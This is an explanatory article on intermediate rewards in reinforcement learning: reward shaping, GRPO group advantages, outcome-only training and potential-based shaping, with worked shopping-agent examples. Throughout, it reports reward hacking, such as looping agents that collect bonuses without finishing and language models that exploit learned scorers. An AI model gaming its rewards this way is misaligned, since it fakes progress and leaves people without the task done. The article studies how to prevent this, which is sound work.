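# Intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning and whether they track final task success

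## What intermediate rewards are and how they can part from success

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Researchers have used the method for board games, robots and, at scale since 2022, large language models. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is now usually a neural network. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

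*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the terms of reinforcement learning usually apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout is the whole response. For an agent that uses tools, the rollout also includes each tool call and its result. Typically every reward is zero except the last, called the outcome reward, which depends on a check meant to detect success. An intermediate reward is any reward or penalty for something other than the final outcome, such as a tool call in the right format, a retrieved document or a subgoal reached. Rewards are sparse if they arrive rarely, usually once at the end, and dense if they arrive at many steps.

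Designers add intermediate rewards because sparse rewards can leave a system with nothing to learn from. If a task takes twenty steps and the policy gets each one right 80% of the time, only about one rollout in ninety succeeds, and the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes long tasks with purely sparse rewards as often unlearnable without reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide the agent.

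But these extra rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended task. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded each time it touches the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Yang and colleagues recount a real case in which a boat-racing program, rewarded for collecting items as well as for winning, circled a small area collecting the same items over and over without finishing the race.

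### Success and the check that stands in for it

Final success means that the system did what the person who set the task wanted. A training program cannot measure this directly, so it uses a verifier, a program or model that checks an output or a state and returns a verdict or score that determines the outcome reward.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) formalises the distinction by assuming a true reward, which nobody can compute, and a proxy reward, which can be measured and which training optimises instead. Each policy then has an average true return and an average proxy return. Training raises the proxy return, which is meant to raise the true return as well.

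Intermediate rewards can fail to track success even when the outcome check works as written. In *RDA* (2026), a simulated humanoid had to push a package. It succeeded by the benchmark's measure but kicked or threw the package instead of pushing it smoothly. This happened both with reward functions written by people and with ones from Eureka, a system that has a language model write reward code. So an intermediate reward can disagree with the outcome check, which can itself disagree with what its designer meant.

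### A shopping agent

Suppose an agent must buy a wireless mouse for under 30 dollars in an online shop. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct order, which ends the attempt. Because orders are rare early in training, the designer also gives it 0.1 each time it presses "add to cart".

| What the agent does | Outcome reward | Cart bonus | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a suitable mouse once and orders it | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
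| Adds a mouse, then stops | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Never reaches the cart | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds and removes the mouse twenty times, never orders | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The looping agent earns more reward than the shopping agent. Looping twenty times, then adding the mouse once more and ordering it, would earn even more, at 3.1. If the number of actions has a known limit, an ideal optimiser would therefore loop until just before the limit and then order. Without a limit, it would never order, because each loop adds 0.1 and ordering would end the rewards.

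### Where intermediate rewards come from

The cart bonus is a hand-written rule, and such rules carry a design prior, meaning an assumption about how success comes about. Here the prior is that purchases pass through the cart, that adding an item is progress whenever it happens, and that ten additions are worth one completed order. A designer would probably not defend the last assumption, but choosing a weight of 0.1 commits them to it.

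*Agent World Model* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a format rule and an end-of-task grade. A malformed tool call ends the rollout immediately with a negative reward. A rollout that runs to the end earns 1.0 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave correct answers and correct formatting equal weight. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the target language, because its model had been mixing languages in its reasoning. That reward slightly lowered measured performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the text more readable. An intermediate reward can therefore capture something users want that the outcome check doesn't measure, in which case developers knowingly accept a somewhat lower score on that check.

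Priors about the order of subgoals are harder to notice, since a list of subgoals looks like a plain description of the task. *MLREF* (2026) uses a language model to write the reward code. It tries to prevent these priors by prompting the model not to assume that the task has well-defined stages, and to think of failures in which an agent appears to progress but never finishes.

Verifier programs are a second source of intermediate rewards. They can run unit tests on half-finished code or, in the shop, check whether the cart now holds a wireless mouse under 30 dollars. This is stricter than counting button presses, because a keyboard in the cart would earn nothing. The prior now lies in the choice of what to test, since someone still has to decide that a correct cart matters, that it comes before payment, and how much reward it earns. A program that checks only the current cart would also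 reward the same mouse each time it reappeared.

The remaining source is the learned scorer, which can be a process reward model or a judge. A process reward model is a neural network that scores the individual steps of a solution, while a judge is a language model that grades work against written criteria. Here the prior is spread over training labels and rubrics, where it is difficult to inspect. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model predicts what an environment will return to an agent, and a judge scores each prediction on five dimensions. The developers chose to weight the dimensions equally and to give their mean nine times the weight of a strict right-or-wrong check by a program. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned scorers can be biased or badly calibrated, and a policy can also exploit them. DeepSeek did not use them for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack them in large-scale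 training.

Even choosing the number of grades on a reward scale involves guesswork. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, describes removing the middle grade from one of the model's agent rewards because it often disagreed with experts' preferences. The report says that using only two grades gave clearer signals and faster learning.

### How training turns rewards into updates

Training algorithms seldom use a raw reward. They use an advantage, which measures how much better an action or rollout did than some baseline; a positive advantage makes the actions behind it more likely, a negative one less likely. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the baseline, and for a language model that network is usually about as large as the model itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did away with it. Their algorithm, Group Relative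 Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts of the same task and lets them serve as one another's baseline. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Group normalisation subtracts the group's mean from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the outcome version, every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. Shao and colleagues also describe a process version, which normalises the scores of individual steps and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from that token onward.

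DeepSeekMath used groups of 64, and DeepSeek-R1 used groups of 16. Some implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that it cannot reach zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations also differ in how they compute the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation because, as Murphy explains, the spread is small on very easy or very hard tasks, and dividing by a small number can make the updates unstable.

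If the policy makes four attempts at the shopping task with only the outcome reward and one succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation (dividing by four) is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero and the reward makes no attempt more or less likely. An attempt that found the right mouse but failed at the payment form counts the same as one that never left the home page. Groups in which every attempt succeeds also give no signal, but there the policy has already mastered the task.

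Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard problems. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems when given sixteen tries at each. The paper calls the problems the model could not solve the dead zone. Training on all-fail groups can still change the model, because GRPO as first published includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the penalty's effect using 190 problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. With the advantages gone, the penalty dominated the updates.

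*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and the model's relative performance. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that the missing training signal hurts performance, because a worse model would fail more problems outright and score lower even if the missing signal had no effect.

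One remedy is to discard groups whose attempts all receive the same reward. The *DAPO* (2025) recipe keeps sampling until every task in the batch has at least one right and one wrong answer. This keeps the uninformative groups out of the update, but the model learns nothing from the discarded tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also lists a second remedy, which is to use a reward with a range of values instead of only pass or fail. Intermediate rewards provide that range. If one of four failed shopping attempts put a mouse in the cart, the 0.1 bonus separates it from the rest and learning can start, although dividing by the spread of the group's rewards can make the small bonus count as much as a larger one.

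Later in training, the same calculation can favor failed attempts. Suppose the policy has improved so that, in a group of four attempts, two buy the mouse directly and two loop twenty times without ordering. The mean return is 1.55 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the direct purchases get an advantage of −1 and the loops get +1. Training then makes buying less likely. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would make the advantages smaller but not change their signs. The policy doesn't need to find the full loop by chance, because even one unnecessary press of the button earns an extra 0.1.

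### Three meanings of "aligned with success"

Researchers who call an intermediate reward aligned with success can mean claims of very different strength.

The weakest way a reward can track success is correlation, where higher reward goes with success in the observed rollouts. In a hypothetical set of ten recorded attempts by an early shopping agent, four add the mouse to the cart and order it, three add it and stall, and three never reach the cart. The cart bonus alone has a correlation of 0.53 with success, and the total reward, including the bonus, has one above 0.99. These correlations don't cover behaviour that emerges later in training, such as loops, which the policy had not yet learned when the attempts were recorded.

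A stronger claim is that the reward and success have the same best policy. This is false of the cart bonus when attempts have no length limit, because the best policy for the bonus never orders. If the designer gives the 0.1 only for the first addition in each attempt, the highest possible return becomes 1.1. Only a correct order reaches it, so the best policy buys the mouse every time. Unlike a correlation, this claim covers behaviour that nobody has yet observed. However, it does not cover policies short of the best, which are the ones the agent follows throughout training.

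The strongest claim is that the reward ranks all policies the same way as success, which is not true of the capped bonus. A policy that orders correctly in 50 of 100 attempts and adds nothing to the cart in the others has an average return of 0.55. A policy that orders correctly in only 46 but adds something to the cart every time averages 0.56, so the reward ranks it higher even though it succeeds less often. Giving the capped bonus only when the order is correct would fix the ranking, because every policy's average return would then be 1.1 times its success rate.

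With that repair, a failed attempt gets zero reward whatever it did along the way, so a group of attempts that all fail again gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. If the shop always responds the same way to the same actions, this is true of any reward with the strongest kind of alignment. Such a reward must give all failed attempts equal returns because they are equally unsuccessful, and an algorithm that uses only each rollout's total can't tell them apart. For that algorithm to learn from a group of failures, the designer has to rank some failures above others, which means guessing which ones are closer to success.

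Researchers hold four views on whether and how to use intermediate rewards. Some would reward only the final outcome. Others accept additional rewards only in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, such as rewards for changes in a number assigned to each state. Advocates of process rewards want to score the steps themselves. A fourth group keeps hand-written rules but makes them secondary to success, for instance by applying their rewards only when the outcome is correct. Much of the dispute is about questions that evidence can settle: whether the training algorithm keeps a small reward small, whether anyone can measure a reward's agreement with success before training, and whether that agreement survives training. A more basic question is whether the final check is itself the right standard.

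## The case for rewarding only the final outcome

Supporters of outcome-only training would give the shopping agent a reward of 1 for a correct order and 0 otherwise. Each intermediate reward adds another way for a policy to earn reward without finishing the task, as the cart bonus showed, and the designer has to get that reward's test, timing and weight right. With the outcome reward alone, a policy can earn reward without finishing the task only if the final check is flawed.

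They also argue that a capable learner finds useful steps without being rewarded for them directly. Suppose half of the agent's attempts sort the results by price, and 60% of these succeed, against 20% of the rest. The average reward is 0.4, so the sorting attempts have an average advantage of +0.2 and the others −0.2, before any division by the spread of the rewards. Training therefore makes sorting more common, although no rule rewards it. A habit that is equally common in successes and failures, such as opening the reviews, has an average advantage of zero. This works only on average over many attempts, and only if some of them succeed.

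### DeepSeek's reasons

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* explains this choice with the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit exploration. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Although no reward depended on length or self-checking, its responses grew longer and came to contain five to seven times as many words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check".

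DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, policies exploit flaws in learned scorers, and retraining the scorers takes extra computing and complicates the training. DeepSeek found these models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computing. It gave no measurements, and said its failure doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

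The reward hacking that DeepSeek measured involved a model that rated the helpfulness of a response's final summary and ignored the reasoning before it. During training, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This result is therefore evidence against learned scorers in general, and only indirectly against rewarding intermediate steps.

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek kept rewards that a program can compute. The accuracy reward compares a boxed answer with the reference answer, or runs code on test cases. The format reward requires the model to put its reasoning between two tags. The two rewards had equal weight, so a wrong answer in the right format could earn as much as a right answer in the wrong format. The format reward is less dangerous than the cart bonus because a response can earn it only once. When every response in a group has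 the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out of the advantages.

DeepSeek tested the effect of its language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training continued. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. Some later recipes depart further from outcome-only rewards. Agent World Model, for example, gives partial credit.

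### Search agents with and without step rewards

A search agent answers questions by alternating between reasoning and queries to a search engine, so finding the right document is an obvious step to reward. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested such a reward. Their outcome check asks whether the agent's answer exactly matches the reference answer. They added a format reward $\lambda_f$ for correct use of the tags that trigger a search, and a retrieval reward $\lambda_r$ for finding a passage that contains the reference answer:

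$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, right format} \\ 1-\lambda_f & \text{right answer, wrong format} \\ \lambda_f+\lambda_r & \text{wrong answer, right format, passage found} \\ \lambda_f & \text{wrong answer, right format, passage not found} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, wrong format} \end{cases}$$

The retrieval reward thus goes only to attempts that fail. With $\lambda_r = 0.1$, average accuracy over seven sets of questions changed as follows:

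| Model size | Algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% |

Accuracy fell in three of the four comparisons, though the smaller changes may be noise. When Jin and colleagues raised $\lambda_r$ further on the larger model, accuracy fell further. They suggest that the outcome reward already teaches good queries, because finding the right passage leads to correct answers. They add that rewarding an exact string match may keep the agent from learning search patterns it otherwise would have.

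Another possible cause is that the retrieval reward reduces what an agent gains by turning a passage it has found into a right answer. Under the formula, with $\lambda_f = 0.4$, the value for the larger model, that gain falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

The format reward did better, raising the 3-billion-parameter base model's accuracy under PPO from 30.3% to 38.9%. A base model has had no training in following instructions, so it often gets the tags wrong, and a search with the wrong tags returns nothing. Across three model sizes and two algorithms, the format reward helped base models in five of six comparisons, but instruction-tuned models in only three of six. It seems to help most when the policy often fails at a necessary step.

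Jin and colleagues also varied the search engine. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped using it. With a weak keyword engine, the agent made more queries, and with a strong engine it made a moderate number. No reward depended on the number of queries, so the agent learned from the outcome how much searching was worthwhile. A bonus for every search would have encouraged it to keep querying the useless engine.

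Papers that introduce step-level methods for search agents often report gains, but they use different document collections and settings. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared four methods using the same code and the same 9,000 training questions. Search-R1 uses only the outcome reward. GiGPO compares actions taken in similar situations across different attempts, while Tree-GRPO splits an attempt into branches and compares them. Both mainly divide credit for the outcome more finely among the steps. IGPO adds a true intermediate reward, based on how much each search increases the log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

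Search-R1, which rewards only the final outcome, had the highest average accuracy in three of five combinations of model and tool-call format, but by only 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 percentage points. It trailed the best method by 3.0 and 1.7 points in the other two. Averaged over all five, Search-R1 and GiGPO tied at 44.4%, ahead of Tree-GRPO at 42.6% and IGPO at 38.7%. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence against IGPO's added reward than against step-level credit in general. In its best setting, IGPO nearly matched Search-R1, but it reached only 29.7% with a base model. Zhao and colleagues think the base model's probabilities were too noisy to show whether a search had helped.

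Zhao and colleagues also found that step-level credit can over-correct an agent's behaviour. At each point in the trained agents' search histories, they had the untrained model write the next query, then compared the documents that the two queries retrieved. The GiGPO agent's queries found 49.6% of the supporting documents, against 40.0% for the untrained model's, but the GiGPO agent searched less often than the outcome-only agent. The IGPO agent averaged three searches per question, and 40% of the documents it retrieved repeated earlier ones, compared with 4% for the outcome-only agent. Zhao and colleagues attribute both habits to how the methods assign credit. GiGPO gives more credit to actions near the end of an attempt, which favours short attempts. IGPO rewards each informative search, and this reward dominates when the final answer is wrong.

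However, outcome-only training made individual queries worse. The trained agent's queries found 37.2% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model's. The agent had learned to search in more varied places, which helped its answers, but not to write better queries.

Outcome rewards can also credit the wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,321 of their training questions had supporting documents missing from the standard collection. The agent trained only on outcome rewards still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably often from memory. For 866 of them, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced whatever searches preceded a correct guess. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by two to six points, more than changing the training method did.

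### When outcome labels are as good as step labels

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, having only one score for each attempt adds surprisingly little statistical difficulty to learning. The usual argument for step labels is that a single score for a long attempt doesn't show which step went wrong. The proof covers learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, which include the true reward for every step under process supervision but only the total under outcome supervision.

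Their method first splits the recorded attempts in half. On one half it looks for a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then uses this function to label the steps in the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. Apart from a constant factor, the error in estimating a policy's average return is at most

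$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares how often the policy takes an action in a given state with how often the recorded attempts did, and is the largest such ratio.

This result is strong because it requires only enough data to cover the individual choices, whereas a simpler analysis would require enough to cover whole paths. Suppose a task has twenty steps with two options at each, the state shows only the step number, and the choices in the recorded attempts were random. If a policy follows one particular path, each of its choices appears in half of the recordings, so $C$ is 2, but the complete path appears only about once in a million recordings.

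If the next steps depend only on the current state, the totals also limit the fitted function's errors in each part of an attempt. Many attempts pass through the same state, arriving by different routes and continuing in different ways. If the function overrates one step and underrates another, the errors may cancel in the total for one combination of route and continuation, but they will show up in the total for another.

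The theorem has several conditions:

- The total must be a sum of step rewards that depend only on the current state and action.
- The true reward function must be among the candidates.
- The recordings must cover what the policies under consideration would do, although a more cautious version of the method needs them to cover only the best policy.

Even then, outcome labels and step labels are equivalent only up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Solving the bound for $n$ gives a factor of $H^3$, or 8,000 for twenty steps, though this is an upper limit and the actual factor may be far lower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses a case in which step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for chains of 20 steps and 21.7 for chains of 100. Savings of this size matter in practice and are consistent with the theorem.

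Coverage is the hardest condition for language models to meet. Their state is usually the whole text so far, so different histories never lead to the same state. In the twenty-step example, $C$ would rise from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the token level, their condition essentially requires coverage of whole attempts. The theorem is therefore more informative about robots or games with compact states than about a model writing a long proof.

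The coverage condition also implies that the recordings contain successes. Suppose the best policy always succeeds and the final state and action show whether an attempt succeeded. If $C$ is 10, at least one in ten recorded attempts should succeed on average. The theorem gives no useful guarantee when the recorded attempts almost never succeed.

### Where outcome-only training stalls

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In mazes, the model had to draw a path from start to goal; in FlowFree, connect coloured endpoints with paths that don't overlap; and in Sokoban, push boxes onto targets. After supervised training on solution videos, it solved 66.1% of the mazes, 2.4% of the FlowFree puzzles and 2.9% of the Sokoban puzzles.

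The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. After 1,000 training steps, success had risen to 72.9% on mazes but was almost unchanged on FlowFree, at 2.5%. They report that this reward also gave little useful signal on Sokoban, but give no figures. With partial credit, for example for connecting colours or filling the grid, success reached 7.9% on FlowFree and 6.1% on Sokoban. Partial credit did not visibly help on mazes, where final success was 72.2%.

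Zhu and colleagues used groups of sixteen attempts. At a success rate of 2.4%, at least 68% of FlowFree groups would contain no success, and more would if the successes were concentrated on a few easy puzzles. Partial credit gave the model something to learn from in these groups, although more than nine in ten FlowFree puzzles remained unsolved. It also had to be combined with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, training could produce implausible images that satisfied parts of the checks.

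Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, argue that where rewards occur matters more than how often. In their grid world, four agents must reach an exit past laser beams. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass. Collecting a gem or leaving through the exit earns a reward, but getting past a laser earns nothing. None of the five algorithms they tested learned to complete the task, even though two were designed to discover subgoals. Those two succeeded once the researchers removed the unrewarded subgoals.

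In a smaller map, Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded each agent the first time it crossed each laser, using a form of reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The agents learned much faster. Delaying the reward by one to four steps made learning worse, and longer delays did more harm, although the number of rewards stayed the same. These agents lacked the broad prior knowledge of a pretrained language model, so the experiment can't show how often language models would get stuck in this way.

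A pretrained model can still get stuck if it rarely takes a necessary step. Jin and colleagues trained a search agent from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for reasoning. It made few search calls early in training, so it had few successful searches to learn from. Under GRPO its final accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 42.0% for a general-purpose model of the same size. Under PPO it slowly learned to search and reached 34.4%.

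### Getting the first successes without step rewards

Supporters of outcome-only rewards can respond to these failures by changing the starting policy, the number of attempts or the tasks instead of the reward.

A warm start trains the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek's results show how much the starting point matters. R1-Zero started out solving 15.6% of its AIME problems, whereas early experiments with two smaller models brought no meaningful improvement. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on AIME through large-scale reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. However, imitation requires good solutions to learn from, which a developer working on the hardest problems may not have.

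More imitation doesn't always help either. When Zhu and colleagues doubled the supervised training from five epochs to ten, success rose only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree and fell from 2.9% to 2.7% on Sokoban. Worked solutions also reflect their writers' assumptions about how to solve a problem. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 that started from a few thousand examples scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to the small number of examples, and the finished model reached 79.8%.

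Taking more samples helps when success is uncommon but not extremely rare. In a twenty-step task where each step succeeds 80% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 17% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has about a 52% chance. If the task has forty steps, only about one attempt in 7,500 succeeds, and it takes about 5,200 attempts to have an even chance of seeing a success. DAPO's resampling directs training to tasks that the policy can sometimes solve, but does not produce successes on the others.

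A curriculum starts with easier tasks and moves on to harder ones. At the same 80% reliability per step, a five-step version of the task succeeds 33% of the time, so almost every group of sixteen attempts contains both successes and failures. If training on short tasks raised reliability to 95% per step, and the skill carried over, the twenty-step task would succeed 36% of the time instead of about 1%. The designer still has to guess which tasks are easier and whether they teach the right skills. But a wrong guess mainly wastes training time, while a badly designed step reward can score failed attempts above successful ones.

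## Add only rewards that cannot change the best policy

Some researchers keep intermediate rewards but restrict their form so that even a bad guess about progress cannot make a failing policy the best one. The standard cautionary example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They gave the agent an extra reward for moving towards the goal. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. Each lap adds to the total reward if the agent is rewarded for moving towards the goal and not penalized for moving away.

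The remedy is to charge the agent for lost progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which could for instance measure how close the bicycle is to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward received $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, and the extra reward is the change in potential. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form leaves the best policy unchanged for any potential, and that no other form of added reward does so in every environment.

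### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an attempt passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted sum of its extra rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)$$

Multiplying out and listing the terms gives

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

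Each state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, so the sum is

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has zero potential, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the extra rewards shift every policy's average return by the same amount. They therefore preserve the whole ranking of policies, not only the best policy. For this reason, some measures of the distance between two reward functions ignore differences that come from a potential.

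The theorem's other half is easiest to see without discounting. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that the extra rewards around any cycle must add up to zero. If they do, any two routes from one state to another must have the same total extra reward, because adding the same return route to either one completes a cycle. A designer could then define each state's potential as the total extra reward along a route to it from some fixed state.

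Suppose the extra rewards do not come from a potential, and two routes to the same place earn extra rewards of 0.3 and 0.1. We can construct an environment where the second route is truly better by 0.1. The extra rewards would then make the first route look better by 0.1, which would change the best policy.

This half of the theorem applies when the designer knows nothing about the environment, and Ng and colleagues allow for exceptions under further assumptions. One exception is the cart bonus given at most once per attempt, which is not a difference of potentials. Buying the mouse remains the best policy under that bonus because a correct order is always possible in that shop.

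### The shopping agent with a potential

The designer can repair the original cart bonus by giving a state a potential of 0.1 if a suitable mouse is in the cart and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.1 for adding the mouse and loses 0.1 for removing it. The potential is always zero at the end of an attempt, so an agent that still has the mouse in its cart loses 0.1 at that point.

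| What the agent does | Outcome reward | Gains in potential | Losses in potential | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a suitable mouse once and orders it | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Adds a mouse, then stops | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Never reaches the cart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds and removes the mouse twenty times, never orders | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

The loop, which earned 2.0 under the original bonus, now earns nothing, and every return equals the outcome reward.

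The rule that potential must be zero at the end of an attempt is easy to overlook. Suppose payment succeeds 5% of the time, and trying to pay ends the attempt with an empty cart whether or not it works. An agent that adds the mouse and tries to pay earns 0.05 on average. If a full cart kept its potential at the end, an agent that added the mouse and then stopped would earn 0.1, so the best policy would never try to pay. With zero potential at the end, stopping earns 0, so trying to pay is better.

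In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) credit this condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ and add that it also applies when a time limit cuts an attempt short.

The formula also needs the discount factor $\gamma$ for these rewards to cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding the mouse gives a reward of 0.099, and removing it one step later gives −0.1, which discounts to −0.099. If a designer left $\gamma$ out of the formula and used plain changes in potential, each loop would gain 0.001 after discounting.

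The outcome version of GRPO compares only whole attempts. Because the returns in the table equal the outcome rewards, it still learns nothing from a group of failures. Leaving some potential at the end of each attempt would give the failures different returns, but it would also remove the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and group normalisation can enlarge the effect of even a small remaining potential. Potential-based rewards can help only algorithms that use the timing of rewards within an attempt.

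### The potential as a first guess

Many such algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the future reward from taking that action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two learners that use Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind. One starts from Q-values $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives extra potential-based rewards. The other starts from $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and receives no extra rewards.

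After each step, Q-learning corrects the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The extra reward adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the first learner's correction. The second learner's higher starting estimates add the same amount, with $\gamma\Phi(s')$ coming from the next state and $-\Phi(s)$ from the current one. The corrections are therefore identical, and by induction they stay identical as long as both learners see the same experience.

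The two learners' Q-values always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, so the two learners behave identically. A potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. It does not affect accurate estimates of an action's advantage, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state equally.

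A potential acts as a set of initial Q-values, so a badly chosen one can still slow learning as much as bad initial values can. Wiewiora points out that when the initial Q-values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal. In environments without randomness, optimistic initial values reduce this to polynomial time.

### Potentials that depend on actions, time or the policy

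Behboudian and colleagues review two later extensions of the theorem. In 2003 Wiewiora and two co-authors let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The learned Q-values are then too low by $\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions, so the agent must add it back before choosing an action. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko let the potential change over time. The terms still cancel as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount it received on arrival, even if the potential has changed since.

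In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the two extensions to turn arbitrary advice into a potential. An expert rewards actions in any way they like, and the agent learns a potential $\Phi_t(s,a)$ from those rewards while it learns the task. They believed that the Q-values would be off by the initial potential $\Phi_0$, and that the agent could ignore this offset if $\Phi_0$ was zero.

Behboudian and colleagues found an error in this argument. When the sum starts at time $t$, the term left over is $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, the negative of the current potential, which does not stay at zero. They tested the method on a two-by-two grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent failed to settle on the best route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back before each choice fixed this. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without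 advice, because the latest potential no longer matched the earlier ones that had shaped its Q-values.

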